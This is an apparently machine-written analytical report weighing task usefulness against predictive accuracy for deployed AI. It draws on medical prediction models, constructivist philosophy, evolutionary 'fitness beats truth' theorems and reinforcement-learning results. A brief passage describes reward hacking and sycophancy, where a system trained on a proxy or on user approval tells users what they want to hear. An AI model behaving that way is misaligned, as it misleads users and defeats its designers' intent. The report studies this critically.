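# Usefulness or accuracy: should deployed AI be tuned to its task or to a true model of the world?

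## The proposal and the choices it runs together

Developers of an artificial intelligence system can aim for task fitness or predictive accuracy. Task fitness is how well the system's outputs serve its stated task, as measured by a score the developers chose. Predictive accuracy is how closely the system's predictions match what happens, whether or not any mismatch affects a decision. The two often improve together, since better forecasts tend to lead to better decisions. But one can also improve without the other, and some philosophers and engineers have argued that developers should then prioritize task fitness and let the system build whatever model of the world makes it effective.

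### A diagnostic aid

ADNEX is a statistical model that estimates the probability that a woman's ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX to illustrate 32 ways of scoring such models, with data on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. Its main example is the common rule of choosing advanced surgery when the estimated risk is 10% or more. This rule is a policy, meaning that it specifies what a system (or the person who follows it) does in each situation. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumor and 164 had a benign one. Of the 316 women below the threshold, 20 had cancer.

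One popular measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. ADNEX scored 0.91, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. If all its estimates were divided by 100, the ranking of patients would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. But no estimate could exceed 1%, so a surgeon who followed the 10% rule would give conservative surgery to all 434 women with cancer. This counts against the AUROC more than against accuracy, because the shrunken estimates are terrible predictions, and a check of calibration, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies, would reveal that.

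A better case for separating the two targets is that ADNEX was somewhat inaccurate in these patients and useful anyway. It underestimated their risk: 23% more of them had cancer than its estimates implied. To measure usefulness, Van Calster and colleagues computed the net benefit, which is the share of true positives minus a weighted share of false positives. The weight comes from the threshold. A surgeon who acts at 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated, so a false positive weighs one ninth as much as a true one:

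414/894 − (1/9) × (164/894) ≈ 0.44

Advanced surgery for all 894 women would yield about 0.43, and advanced surgery for none would yield zero. Compared with operating on everyone this way, ADNEX spares 296 women an advanced operation they did not need but misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 cancers offset 180 of the spared operations, leaving a net gain of 116. The model's underestimates did little harm because most of them changed no decision. For example, a woman whose true risk is 40% has the same operation if the model gives 30%.

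A model can also stay accurate, or become more accurate, while patients do worse. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. Its researchers use past records to predict six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and the center reserves the therapy for patients with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the policy withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited. They die even earlier, and the model then separates short survivors from long ones better than before.

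The center's model accurately predicted how long patients live under the old policy, but the decision depended on how long each would live with radiotherapy and without it. In this report, a world model is whatever in a system predicts what will happen in its environment, including after the system's own actions. The survival model did not predict what would happen after its own actions. Its deployment also caused a distribution shift, a change between the conditions in which developers trained a system and those it meets in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simplified setting with one yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody. They prove that, in this setting, if a model's probabilities are right both before and after deployment, then it changed no treatments, or only treatments that had no effect.

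### Bakin's proposal

Sergei Bakin's *Principles of Knowledge Construction in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in the Russian journal *DISCOURSE*, turns the preference for usefulness into a general theory of machine knowledge. It starts from the radical constructivism of Ernst von Glasersfeld, who held that nobody can step outside experience to compare knowledge with reality. On this view, knowledge is a construction, and its test is functional suitability, meaning whether it lets its holder act effectively.

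Bakin thinks most machine learning rests on the opposite assumption, that data are a sample of an objective world and the finished model is a fixed reflection of it. In his view, developers therefore overlook how the choice of sensors, the preprocessing and the surrounding culture shaped the data, and their models cannot adapt to changing data without full retraining. He also blames demands for speed and scale for producing systems whose decisions human experts cannot interpret, though he grants that the link between this opacity and realism is indirect.

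He wants developers to shift their attention from abstract accuracy metrics to functional adequacy in a "target environment", the field where the system will work. Continuous learning should replace one-off training on a fixed dataset, so that user feedback keeps revising the model. He argues that no system can learn from a blank slate, so people should supply its starting schemes and validate them first. He uses "validate" to mean giving the schemes the status of a shared basis that works in practice, rather than checking them against the facts.

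A convinced realist could accept some of this. Bakin's examples of target environments are medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, whose demands, he says, include distorted data, incomplete data and the need to work with human experts. A system that does well only on a tidy dataset fails his test, but it also fails a properly run test of accuracy. Medical statisticians already ask for external validation, which means testing on patients from another place, period or setting. ADNEX's developers built it on women recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the 894 women above came later, between 2015 and 2019. To that extent Bakin is asking for more realistic testing, which a realist can support because it measures accuracy better.

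The more distinctive part of the proposal, that adequacy should replace correspondence as the standard, rests on philosophical argument alone. Bakin reports no experiments and does not compare a system tuned for adequacy with one tuned for accuracy. He also does not discuss harm to third parties. He comes closest when he remarks that criteria of adequacy, such as the labels in a dataset, form in a particular social setting and depend on the user's interpretation. He is criticizing developers who treat user feedback as an objective signal, and he does not ask what happens when people in that setting disagree.

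### The world as its own model

Robotics had a version of the idea decades earlier. In the traditional design, a perception module delivered a symbolic description of the surroundings to a central reasoner. Rodney Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, objected that the right description depends on the task. A machine trying to reach some bananas needs to represent boxes, bananas and what is above what, but it needs a quite different description to decide whether the bananas are rotten. He proposed doing without the central description, because "the world is its own best model". He argued that the world is always up to date and leaves out no detail, so a robot can rely on it by sensing it appropriately and often enough. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, accordingly proposed building the robot from independent parts that each connect directly to the world through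 perception and action, and only loosely to one another.

Herbert, a robot from Brooks's group at MIT, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. The module that found cans lined the robot up with one but sent no message to the arm. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and started their search when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. No part of Herbert predicted what would happen next, so a person could hand it a can and it would carry on as usual.

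Herbert did its task with almost no world model, but the task suited this approach because Herbert's sensors could detect whatever it needed to know when it needed to know it. A surgeon choosing an operation cannot tell by looking whether the tumor is malignant, which is why ADNEX exists. Brooks himself accepted some use of internal models. Another of his robots, Toto, recognized landmarks and linked neighboring ones into a map, spread over many small modules, that it used to get around. Once its builders added expectations about what should come next, Toto could find its place on the map again after getting lost. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks lists representations, expectations, plans and goals among the features that robots of this style had come to use.

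### Three separate choices

Bakin's doctrine joins three decisions that developers can make separately: what a system represents, what they train it on, and how they judge it.

The first choice concerns representation. Calling knowledge a construction does not settle whether a system should predict its surroundings. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023), a survey that Bakin cites, covers decades of programs in the tradition of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children build their knowledge by acting. Gary Drescher's program, one of the best known, is thoroughly constructivist, and it mainly makes predictions. Its unit of knowledge has three parts: a context, an action and a result. One such unit might be "hand visible at position X, move hand backward, hand visible at position Y". This predicts what follows an action, so by the definition above it is a small world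 model.

Training involves a separate choice, the objective, which is the quantity that the learning procedure tries to increase or decrease. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the objective is usually to maximize reward, a number the system receives for its actions. For a system that makes predictions, developers can choose between a prediction loss, which penalizes the gap between prediction and outcome, and a decision loss, which penalizes how much worse the result is when someone acts on the prediction instead of the truth.

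Suppose a woman has cancer and the model puts her risk at 11%. A prediction loss penalizes that estimate heavily, and would penalize an estimate of 9% only slightly more. Under a decision loss with the 10% rule, the penalty at 11% is zero because she gets the right operation, but at 9% it is the full harm of a missed cancer. That harm is an example of regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available.

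The difference matters most when the model class is misspecified, meaning that none of the candidate models matches the process that produced the data. If a developer fits a straight line to a curved relationship, for example, some error will remain wherever the line goes, and the choice of loss determines where on the curve that error falls.

The next choice is how to judge the model, which can involve a different measure from the one used in training. Developers commonly fit models like ADNEX with a prediction loss, and Van Calster and colleagues then ask whether the result leads to better decisions. They want evidence of both predictive performance and usefulness for decisions. They argue that net benefit can show that a model is worth using, which good discrimination and calibration cannot do. But calibration helps to explain why a model performs poorly in a new hospital, and poor calibration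 can make using a model worse than using none.

They also show how much the choice of score matters. When they recalibrated ADNEX to bring its risks closer to the observed frequencies, several common scores at the 10% threshold got markedly worse. One was classification accuracy, the share of patients whom the model puts on the correct side of the threshold. Classification accuracy treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equal mistakes, and a developer who relied on it would have rejected the version with the truer risk estimates. Bakin's suspicion of accuracy metrics is fair for classification accuracy, but it doesn't extend to calibration.

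A score is a proxy objective when it stands in for something people want but cannot measure directly. Net benefit is also a proxy, since it counts operations and cancers but not how long patients live. Training a system on a proxy can lead to reward hacking, in which the system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. A conversational system that learns from users' approval can do this through sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

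### Whose usefulness

A claim that a model is useful needs to say for whom. Calculating net benefit requires a judgment about how many unnecessary operations are as bad as one missed cancer, and the patient records do not contain that judgment. Van Calster and colleagues note that it may vary with the patient, the clinician and the health system. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced risk thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%. At 5%, one missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary advanced operations, while at 40% it counts as much as 1.5.

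Suppose a hospital has fixed its rule at 10%, but its patients hold the first view. To them, the 20 cancers that the rule misses are as bad as 380 unnecessary operations, which is more than the 296 it avoids. Advanced surgery for everyone would have suited these patients better, though neither the model nor its accuracy has changed. They could apply their own threshold if they saw the probability itself, but not if the system gave only a yes or a no that its developers had tuned to somebody else's values. With the threshold matched to the exchange rate, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either blanket policy over the whole range from 5% to 40%. A well-calibrated probability can serve people who want different things, which is a practical reason to care about accuracy that even a constructivist could accept.

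Operators, the organizations that run a system, have their own aims. The cancer center in the radiotherapy example set out to reduce over-treatment. Its new policy would have scored as a success if the score counted only the side effects avoided. The shortened lives of patients with fast-growing tumors would be harm outside the task, damage to people or things that the task's score does not count.

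Those patients at least appear in the center's records. Autonomous driving, Bakin's other example, affects people who have no dealings with the operator. The continuous learning he describes relies on corrections from the user. A passenger can complain that the ride was slow, but a cyclist whom the car passed too closely sends no feedback, so the car could become more adequate for its passengers while becoming more dangerous to cyclists.

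## Arguments from philosophy and from models of evolution

### Von Glasersfeld's argument

Bakin's standard of functional suitability comes from Ernst von Glasersfeld. Von Glasersfeld's essay *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism*, which first appeared in German in 1981, starts from the Greek skeptics' doubt about perception. Someone who wonders whether an apple is really as yellow and sweet as it seems can look again or take another bite, but each check only yields another perception. Nobody can compare the perception with the apple as it was before anyone perceived it. Von Glasersfeld added a point from Immanuel Kant, who held that space and time belong to our way of experiencing. If Kant was right, people cannot even be sure that the world outside experience contains separate things such as apples.

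Von Glasersfeld then argued that an idea's success proves little about the world. A key fits a lock if it opens it, and burglars open doors with keys shaped quite differently from the owner's, so a working key reveals little about the lock. He contrasted this fit with a match, such as new paint that is the same color as the wall. In his view, evolution produces only fit. The environment eliminates organisms that cannot live in it and leaves the others alone, so the survivors' traits are not pictures of their surroundings. Ideas likewise either hold up against experience or fail. An idea that holds up gives people one workable way to reach a goal they have chosen, but it does not show how many other ways exist.

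He concluded that people should judge knowledge by its viability. An idea is viable if it stands up to experience and helps people predict events and bring them about or avoid them. The world beyond experience becomes apparent only when an idea fails, and even then people can describe the failure only in the concepts they used to build the idea. He compared this to a bricklayer who discovers that every opening in a wall needs an arch. The bricklayer may take this for a law of the world, but it comes from building with bricks.

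Even if von Glasersfeld is right that nobody can compare knowledge with reality as it is apart from experience, predictive accuracy does not require that comparison, so his point does not make it the wrong target. After surgery, a pathologist can examine the tumor that ADNEX assessed, and anyone can compare the estimate with the pathologist's report because both belong to experience. Von Glasersfeld could hardly object, since he made successful prediction part of viability.

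He also rejects the claim that a model must resemble reality if it predicts well. Models with quite different internal parts can predict the same events, so a developer who has tested only the predictions doesn't know which parts correspond to anything real. This warning is useful because two models that agree on every case so far may disagree on the next one. But developers find that out by testing the models' predictions under more conditions, which means asking for more accuracy.

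Viability is also too coarse a standard for most of the choices developers face, because they usually have to rank systems that all work. Von Glasersfeld held that a species either survives or dies out, and that only an observer who brings in other values, such as economy or elegance, can rank the survivors. Advanced surgery for every woman in the ADNEX data would also have been workable, and ranking it below the model requires deciding how many unnecessary operations are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. Constructivism does not provide a way to decide that. It also leaves open whose experience counts. Although von Glasersfeld held people responsible for what they think and do, on his account an idea fails in the experience of the person who holds it, and that person may never experience the harm it does to others.

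### A trial with prosthetic hands

Nowak, Castellini and Massironi (2018), in *Applying radical constructivism to machine learning*, tested the philosophy in practice on myocontrol, in which sensors on the arm pick up muscle signals and software turns them into movements of an artificial hand. After more than 40 years of research, as many as 75% of users in some studies reject these devices, mainly because the software often fails to predict which movement the person intends.

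They built an interactive machine-learning system, in which the person keeps teaching the device during use and the two adapt to each other. In a pilot study, they compared it with a conventional machine-learning system by having participants try to reach goals in a task that mimicked controlling a prosthetic hand and wrist. Nowak (2023), in *Co-Adaptation in Upper-Limb Prosthetics*, illustrates one version of such a task, in which a screen shows one hand demonstrating an action and the participant tries to copy it by controlling a second hand.

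The constructivist system did not do noticeably better than the conventional approach. One commentary in the journal, *The EMG Properties Limit Ultimate Classification Accuracy in Machine Learning* (2018), called this unsurprising. It argued that the electrical muscle signal limits performance because it is a poor basis for control and hard to record stably, so a better learning method can help little. Cariani (2018), in *Choosing the Right Observables*, suspected that the setup lacked crucial signals of touch and limb position. He added that a trainable machine cannot add a new kind of measurement by itself, so its designers must foresee which ones it needs. This limits what Bakin can expect from continuous learning, since user feedback can change how a system uses its inputs but cannot supply missing ones.

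Other commentators questioned the theory. Bettoni (2018), in *Diving Deeply into Radical Constructivism*, asked for operational definitions of its central concepts, including viability. Without them, an experimenter cannot tell whether one system is more viable than another. Flament-Fultot (2018), in *Are Our Limbs Agents that Need to Estimate Our Intentions?*, argued that Nowak and colleagues had missed the distinction between realism and representationalism. Realism is the view that a world exists independently of observers, while representationalism is the view that minds work by building inner descriptions of that world. Brooks's can-collecting robot illustrates the difference because it relied on a real office but built almost no internal description of it.

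In *Authors' Response* (2018), Nowak, Castellini and Massironi accepted that their pilot experiment had design weaknesses, which might explain what they called its "poor results". Five years later, however, in a dissertation that reprints the pilot, Nowak concluded that interaction does improve prosthetic control. Nowak also reported a long-term study of one amputee, who learned to use an incrementally trained controller effectively and was highly satisfied with it.

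Those results support interactive learning more than constructivism, because a realist can also let users correct a device. The pilot could not have separated interactive learning from constructivism either, because both systems had to turn muscle signals into the movement the person wanted. Even a clear win would not have shown that predicting the person's intention was the wrong aim. Bettoni and Castellini (2021), in *Interaction in Assistive Robotics*, came closer to a real alternative by proposing that developers stop trying to guess intended movements and aim to create new "circular reactions", Piaget's term for actions that a learner repeats because of their effects.

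### How fitness could beat truth

The study of evolution provides a mathematical argument for usefulness. The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his coworkers argue that natural selection favors animals whose perceptions are tuned to reproductive success over animals that perceive the world accurately. Hoffman's *The Interface Theory of Perception* compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be green and rectangular although the file is neither, and the icon is useful because it hides the circuits and voltages underneath.

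The idea is most plausible when payoffs peak at a middle quantity. Animals can die from too little water or too much. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. Suppose that pools have six equally common salt levels, and that eggs laid at levels 1 to 6 produce 0, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 0 tadpoles. The frog must choose between two random pools, but its senses can sort pools into only two kinds. If it perceives salt as low (levels 1 to 3) or high (4 to 6), its perception doesn't help, because both kinds yield 5 tadpoles on average. If it can tell the two middle levels from the other four, it can choose a middle-level pool whenever one is available, and it averages about 6.7 tadpoles. In early simulations by Hoffman's group, perceptual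 systems of this second type took over the population and the accurate ones died out.

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, turned the idea into a theorem. Unlike the two frogs, the competitors in the theorem share the same senses but use them differently. Each organism receives a sensation x but cannot observe the state of the world w that caused it. It knows how common each state is, how likely each state is to cause each sensation, and the payoff f(w) in each state. Bayes' rule then gives P(w | x), the probability of each state given the sensation.

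An organism that follows the Truth strategy works out the single most probable state for each sensation, and chooses the sensation whose state has the highest payoff. An organism that follows the Fitness-only strategy averages the payoff over all the states, weighted by their probabilities:

F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w | x)

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3 to the organism that eats them. It has to choose between two sensations:

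| Sensation | Chance of food worth 20 | Chance of food worth 4 | Chance of food worth 3 | Payoff of most probable food | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 4 | 5.0 |
| B | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 3 | 6.6 |

The truth strategy chooses A, because 4 is more than 3, and earns 5 on average. The fitness-only strategy earns 6.6 by choosing B, which has a one-in-five chance of being the best food.

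In the evolutionary game, two organisms compete for territories. One picks first, the other picks from what is left, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common in the population. Fitness-only ranks territories by their average payoff, so the territory it ranks highest has an average payoff at least as high as the one Truth ranks highest. If the two strategies rank different territories highest, Fitness-only generally gets a higher payoff than Truth against either strategy, and in a very large population it drives Truth to extinction.

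The theorem also gives a lower bound on how often this happens. With n possible sensations, Prakash and colleagues count n ways for the favorites to coincide, set against n(n − 1)/2 ways of pairing territories. They therefore put the probability of coincidence at 2/(n − 1), and the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates at no less than

1 − 2/(n − 1) = (n − 3)/(n − 1)

This is 0.8 for 11 sensations and 0.98 for 101.

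These probabilities range over all possible payoff functions, including ones that vary with no relation to how the world is organized, and the bound depends heavily on including them. If each sensation had only one possible cause, the two strategies would always agree, however many sensations there were. They would also usually agree if each sensation covered a narrow range of similar states with similar payoffs, since the most probable state would then have a payoff close to the average. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, a related paper, puts the burden of proof on those who think selection favors accurate perception, saying they must supply restrictive assumptions about payoffs without circular reasoning.

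### What the Truth strategy discards

The truth strategy loses the food game because it ignores most of the available information. A surgeon who used ADNEX that way would treat every tumor with an estimated risk of malignancy below 50% as benign. The 10% rule uses the same probabilities but also accounts for the consequences.

Prakash and colleagues chose the most-probable-state rule because it is the most likely to identify the true state, though they acknowledge that other definitions of error lead to other estimates. They describe Fitness-only as averaging over all possible states of the world. Standard decision theory recommends this to anyone who has probabilities and cares about results, and a realist can follow that advice without giving up realism.

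The payoffs are also facts about the world. The Fitness-only organism needs correct figures for how common each food is, which sensations it causes and how nourishing it is to calculate its averages. If it believed the best food was ten times rarer than it is, it would rate A at about 3.9 and B at about 3.7, and would make the same mistake as Truth. Hoffman stresses that fitness depends on the organism, its state and its action as well as on the world. Raw beef is good for a hungry cheetah that wants to eat, but not for a sated one that wants to mate, and not for a cow. Even so, a prediction that this beef will feed this cheetah can be right or wrong. Fitness-only wins by predicting payoffs accurately, so the theorem counts against acting on a single best guess about the world but doesn't weaken the case for predictive accuracy.

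Some specific inaccuracies may still help. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that is more likely to survive because it sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away. The same commenter cites Adrienne Prettyman's work on real cases in which systematic errors in human spatial vision help people tell things apart. But Peacocke's animal could do just as well by seeing 30 feet correctly and fleeing at a greater distance, much as a surgeon can follow the 10% rule without pretending that the risk is higher. The false distance helps only if the animal's rule for fleeing is harder to change than its eyesight, and it would hurt the animal when it had to judge a jump.

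### Several needs, one set of senses

The frog also has to eat, and Berke and colleagues suppose that the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. To extend the example above, say that the food in a pool is worth 6 points at salt level 1 and one point less at each higher level. The table shows how well each kind of perception serves the frog when it chooses between two random pools.

| What the frog can tell apart | Average tadpoles | Average food |
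|---|---|---|
| Low levels (1–3) from high levels (4–6) | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Middle levels (3–4) from the rest | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| All six levels | 7.2 | 4.5 |

A frog whose perception suits egg-laying finds food no better than if it chose at random. A frog that could switch between the two coarse kinds of perception would do well at both tasks, but Berke and colleagues argue that perception generally cannot switch like this. A stick, for example, looks much the same to a person who wants to burn it as to one who wants to fight with it.

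Berke and colleagues tested the argument with genetic algorithms, which are programs that imitate evolution. Each simulated agent starts with an arbitrary mapping from resources to perceptions and then forages. Agents that collect more are more likely to have offspring, which combine their parents' mappings with occasional mutations. Earlier simulations had used one payoff function. As the researchers added independent ones, the fittest agents came to have perceptual systems that were both tuned to payoffs and accurate.

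Prakash and colleagues anticipated an objection about changing needs, and replied that at any given moment both strategies face the same payoff function, so the proof still applies. But Fitness-only can adjust to a new payoff function only because it has the probability of every state of the world. An animal that had stored only the two averages in the food example, 5 for A and 6.6 for B, could not work out what to do when its needs changed.

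Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, enumerated every possible representation of a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. They considered three tasks: name the left digit, name the right digit, or say whether the digits differ. A representation that only separates 00 and 01 from 10 and 11 contains one bit of information and solves the left-digit task perfectly. One that merges 00 with 10 and keeps the other two states apart contains 1.5 bits on average but allows only 75% accuracy on that task. A representation with less information can therefore do better if it keeps the distinctions the task needs, though adding distinctions to a representation never lowers its best achievable score unless they carry a penalty. Of the 15 possible representations, only the one that separates all four states can solve more than one of the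 tasks perfectly.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a more general result, which he applies to trained systems as well as evolved ones. It concerns any system that uses one fixed encoding for a range of tasks. For each pair of world states, he averages over the tasks how differently they value the two states:

σ²(w₁, w₂) = average of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²

Tasks that are more frequent or more important get more weight. If the result is zero, the two states don't differ for any weighted task, and merging them does no harm. If it is positive, merging them increases the expected error. The best encoding therefore preserves exactly the distinctions that the tasks require, which Dalla Riva calls ecological veridicality. With a single task, an encoding tuned to payoffs can beat one that tracks the truth, as Hoffman's group found. As the tasks become more varied, the encoding has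 to preserve more of the world.

The proof measures performance by squared error in estimating a number, which is a simpler task than most real ones. It also gives no weight to a harm that appears in none of the tasks, so the best encoding may leave out what the system would need to know to avoid causing that harm.

Dalla Riva also repeats an earlier critic's point about control. An animal that perceives only that its salt level is wrong cannot tell whether it needs more salt or less. So a payoff that peaks in the middle is a reason to perceive the quantity itself, even though such payoffs had made the case for tuned perception look strong.

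### Geometry and Hoffman's answers

In *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, Worden (2024) argues that fitness beats truth only when an animal has very few possible actions. For a simple choice, a shortcut may work as well as full inference. But an animal can move in a vast number of ways, all constrained by the same geometry. For example, if a bee assumes that an object stays still, it can estimate the object's position from bearings taken at successive points on its path, and use that estimate either to land there or to avoid a collision. Mistakes can be fatal at any moment, and Worden notes that this pressure has continued for more than 500 million years. He concludes that animals' models of nearby space should be almost as good as their senses permit.

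This supplies the kind of assumption about payoffs that *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* requires, but the evidence that animals meet the standard is weaker. Some of it is informal, such as the observation that tiny insects land precisely on irregular surfaces. Worden's computer program calculates how well an ideal bee or bat could locate objects, which does not establish how well real ones do. Brooks's robot reached for cans without a map of the office, so some movements don't require one. The argument is stronger for an animal that has to spot predators or prey while it is moving. The whole scene then shifts across its field of view, and it may need to know where the stationary objects are before it can tell what else is moving.

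Hoffman's main answer to arguments from successful action is another theorem, the Invention of Symmetry. According to this theorem, a creature could perceive three-dimensional space and act in it with perfectly predictable results, yet this would reveal nothing about objective reality except a minimum number of states. He uses it to answer people who ask how engineers could land a spacecraft on Mars if perception were not accurate. *Objects of consciousness* (Hoffman and Prakash, 2014) includes the objection that perceiving the truth improves fitness when a tiger is charging. Hoffman answers a similar challenge about a rattlesnake by saying that people must take their perceptions seriously but not literally, just as he would not carelessly drag an important file's icon to the trash, though he knows the file is not a green rectangle.

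Critics also say that Hoffman refutes himself, because the theory of evolution assumes that organisms, food and DNA exist in space and time. He answers that the theorem needs only the theory's abstract core of variation, selection and retention. In *There will never be a theory of everything*, he adds that scientific theories are provisional and lead to their own replacements. The argument is also conditional in the abstract of the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), which starts from the assumption that perception infers states of the objective world and examines what would follow.

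These answers matter more for metaphysics than for the choice between usefulness and accuracy. Hoffman grants that people can predict the results of their actions extremely well. An interface good enough to land a spacecraft on Mars lets people predict very accurately, whatever the reality behind it is like.

### From animals to machines

Von Glasersfeld's first premise is much weaker when applied to machines. People cannot step outside their own experience to check it, but an engineer can check a robot's map by walking around the office. The engineer's view of the office may also be a construction, but the robot's users share it.

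The argument from several needs also applies to machines that serve many purposes through one fixed representation, and a separate theorem about general agents, covered in the next section, supports the same conclusion. The argument is weaker for a machine with a single job. Developers also have options that Berke and colleagues say animals lack, such as building a separate system for each task or changing the representation when the goal changes.

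Tuning to a payoff can also fail under distribution shift. Hoffman describes Australian jewel beetles whose females are dimpled, glossy and brown. Males reproduced successfully for thousands of years, but now they also try to mate with beer bottles that have the same features. Some insects that use polarized light to find water are drawn to asphalt and oil slicks, which kill them. Hoffman presents these cases as evidence that senses evolved for reproduction rather than truth. They also show that a cue that worked well can become harmful when the surroundings change.

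The most important difference is that the Fitness Beats Truth theorem assumes that the organism has the correct payoff function, whereas developers have to write a score, which may omit things that people care about. Natural selection offers no guidance on these omissions, because a cheetah's fitness does not depend on how much the gazelle suffers.

Suppose that the best food in the earlier example, worth 20 to the eater, also does 30 points of damage to the eater's neighbors. Counting this damage, sensation A is worth about 2.7 on average and B 0.6, but a system tuned to the eater's payoff would still choose B. Its developers could correct the choice by entering the new payoffs if the system had kept the probability of each food, but they would have to retrain it if it had kept only the two averages.

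## Theorems on how much of the world a task requires

Researchers in reinforcement learning have proved several theorems about how much of the world a system has to capture for a given range of uses. Some concern models that developers build on purpose, and others concern agents (systems that choose actions to reach goals), including agents whose developers never gave them a model.

### Models that give the same values

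Many reinforcement-learning programs plan with a value function, which gives each state of the world a number for the reward the agent can expect from there on. The program improves these numbers by looking one step ahead. If v is the current value function, the updated value of state s under policy π is

T_π v(s) = average of [reward now + γ × v(next state)]

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To calculate the average, the program needs a model. The model consists of the rewards and the transition probabilities, which are the chances that each action in each state leads to each next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if they give identical updates for every policy and function in the set.

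Suppose an action leads to state A, B or C with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the value function rates these states 0, 5 and 10. The average next value is 5. A model with probabilities 0.5, 0 and 0.5 also gives 5, so it works for this value function even though it rules out the most likely outcome. Now suppose the model must also work with a second value function, which rates the states 0, 10 and 0. The true average is 6, but the model gives 0. Only the true probabilities give the right average for both functions.

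Adding policies or value functions can therefore shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound on how fast it shrinks. Take |S| states, |A| actions, m policies and k value functions, and suppose that no policy or function is a combination of the others. The number of free dimensions, meaning quantities in the model that could still vary independently, is then at most

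|S| (|S||A| − mk)

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 state-action pairs. Each pair needs ten probabilities that sum to one, so nine are free. That makes 360 free dimensions before anyone specifies a use. Specifying four policies and five value functions leaves at most 10 × (40 − 20) = 200 free dimensions. Specifying four policies and ten value functions leaves none, so only the true model remains.

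The model is tested on each pairing of a policy with a value function, so the two numbers multiply. Four policies are enough here, for example if each always takes a different action. With only three, the bound stays at 100 even with ten value functions, because part of what the actions do remains untested. If a driving program compares only policies that never brake, for instance, its model can be wrong about braking.

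Developers may welcome a large set of acceptable models, since they can pick the one that is easiest to learn. The choice also matters when no model in the class is correct. In a simplified version of an example from Grimm and colleagues, a robot stays where it is with probability 0.5, reaches its charger with probability 0.1 and enters a hallway with probability 0.4. Its model has one adjustable number, the chance of staying, and splits the remainder evenly between the other two places. Maximum likelihood, a standard prediction loss, selects the model that makes the observed moves most probable. This sets the chance of staying to 0.5, which is correct, but puts the charger at 0.25. If only the charger has any value, 0.8 is a better setting because it gives the charger its correct probability of 0.1, even though the other two probabilities are wrong.

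Training for value equivalence is thus a form of decision loss. In experiments on small navigation, catching and pole-balancing tasks, it generally led to better policies than maximum likelihood, especially when the models had little capacity. Grimm and colleagues also suggest that value equivalence helps explain the success of programs such as MuZero, which learned its own model for playing board games and Atari games.

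### One reward or many

The result that only the true model passes depends on testing models with arbitrary value functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) uses a weaker test, in which a model only has to give the right total reward for each policy from each state. For a single fixed reward, many models can pass this test even when it covers every policy, and planning with any of them produces a policy that is optimal in the real environment. For example, if the background of an image has no effect on the reward, the model can predict anything about the background.

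A system with one unchanging reward may therefore never need a complete world model, however far ahead it plans. But the collapse to the true model returns if the reward can change. In the ten-state example, ten independent rewards give each policy ten independent value functions. If a model matches all ten for each of the four policies that always repeat one action, it must be the true model. This agrees with Dalla Riva's result about fixed encodings that serve varied tasks.

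A guarantee that a policy is optimal covers only the reward the developers wrote. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for arriving quickly, and driving through puddles does not slow it down. A model that is wrong about whom the robot splashes can still produce an optimal policy for that reward. The splashing is a harm outside the task, so the model need not represent it accurately, just as it need not represent the background of the image.

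### What an agent's choices reveal

Value equivalence applies when a program has a model to plan with. Model-free agents have none and learn directly which actions lead to success. Brooks expected robots to manage in a similar way, by relying on the world itself. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent which does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must still have learned the transition probabilities of its environment, in the sense that anyone who can observe how it responds to different goals can work those probabilities out.

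Richens and colleagues point out that an older result, Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, shows much less than its reputation suggests. It is known for a similar claim, that any good controller of a system must be a model of it, but the theorem's "model" is just a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the rule could assign the same action to all of them.

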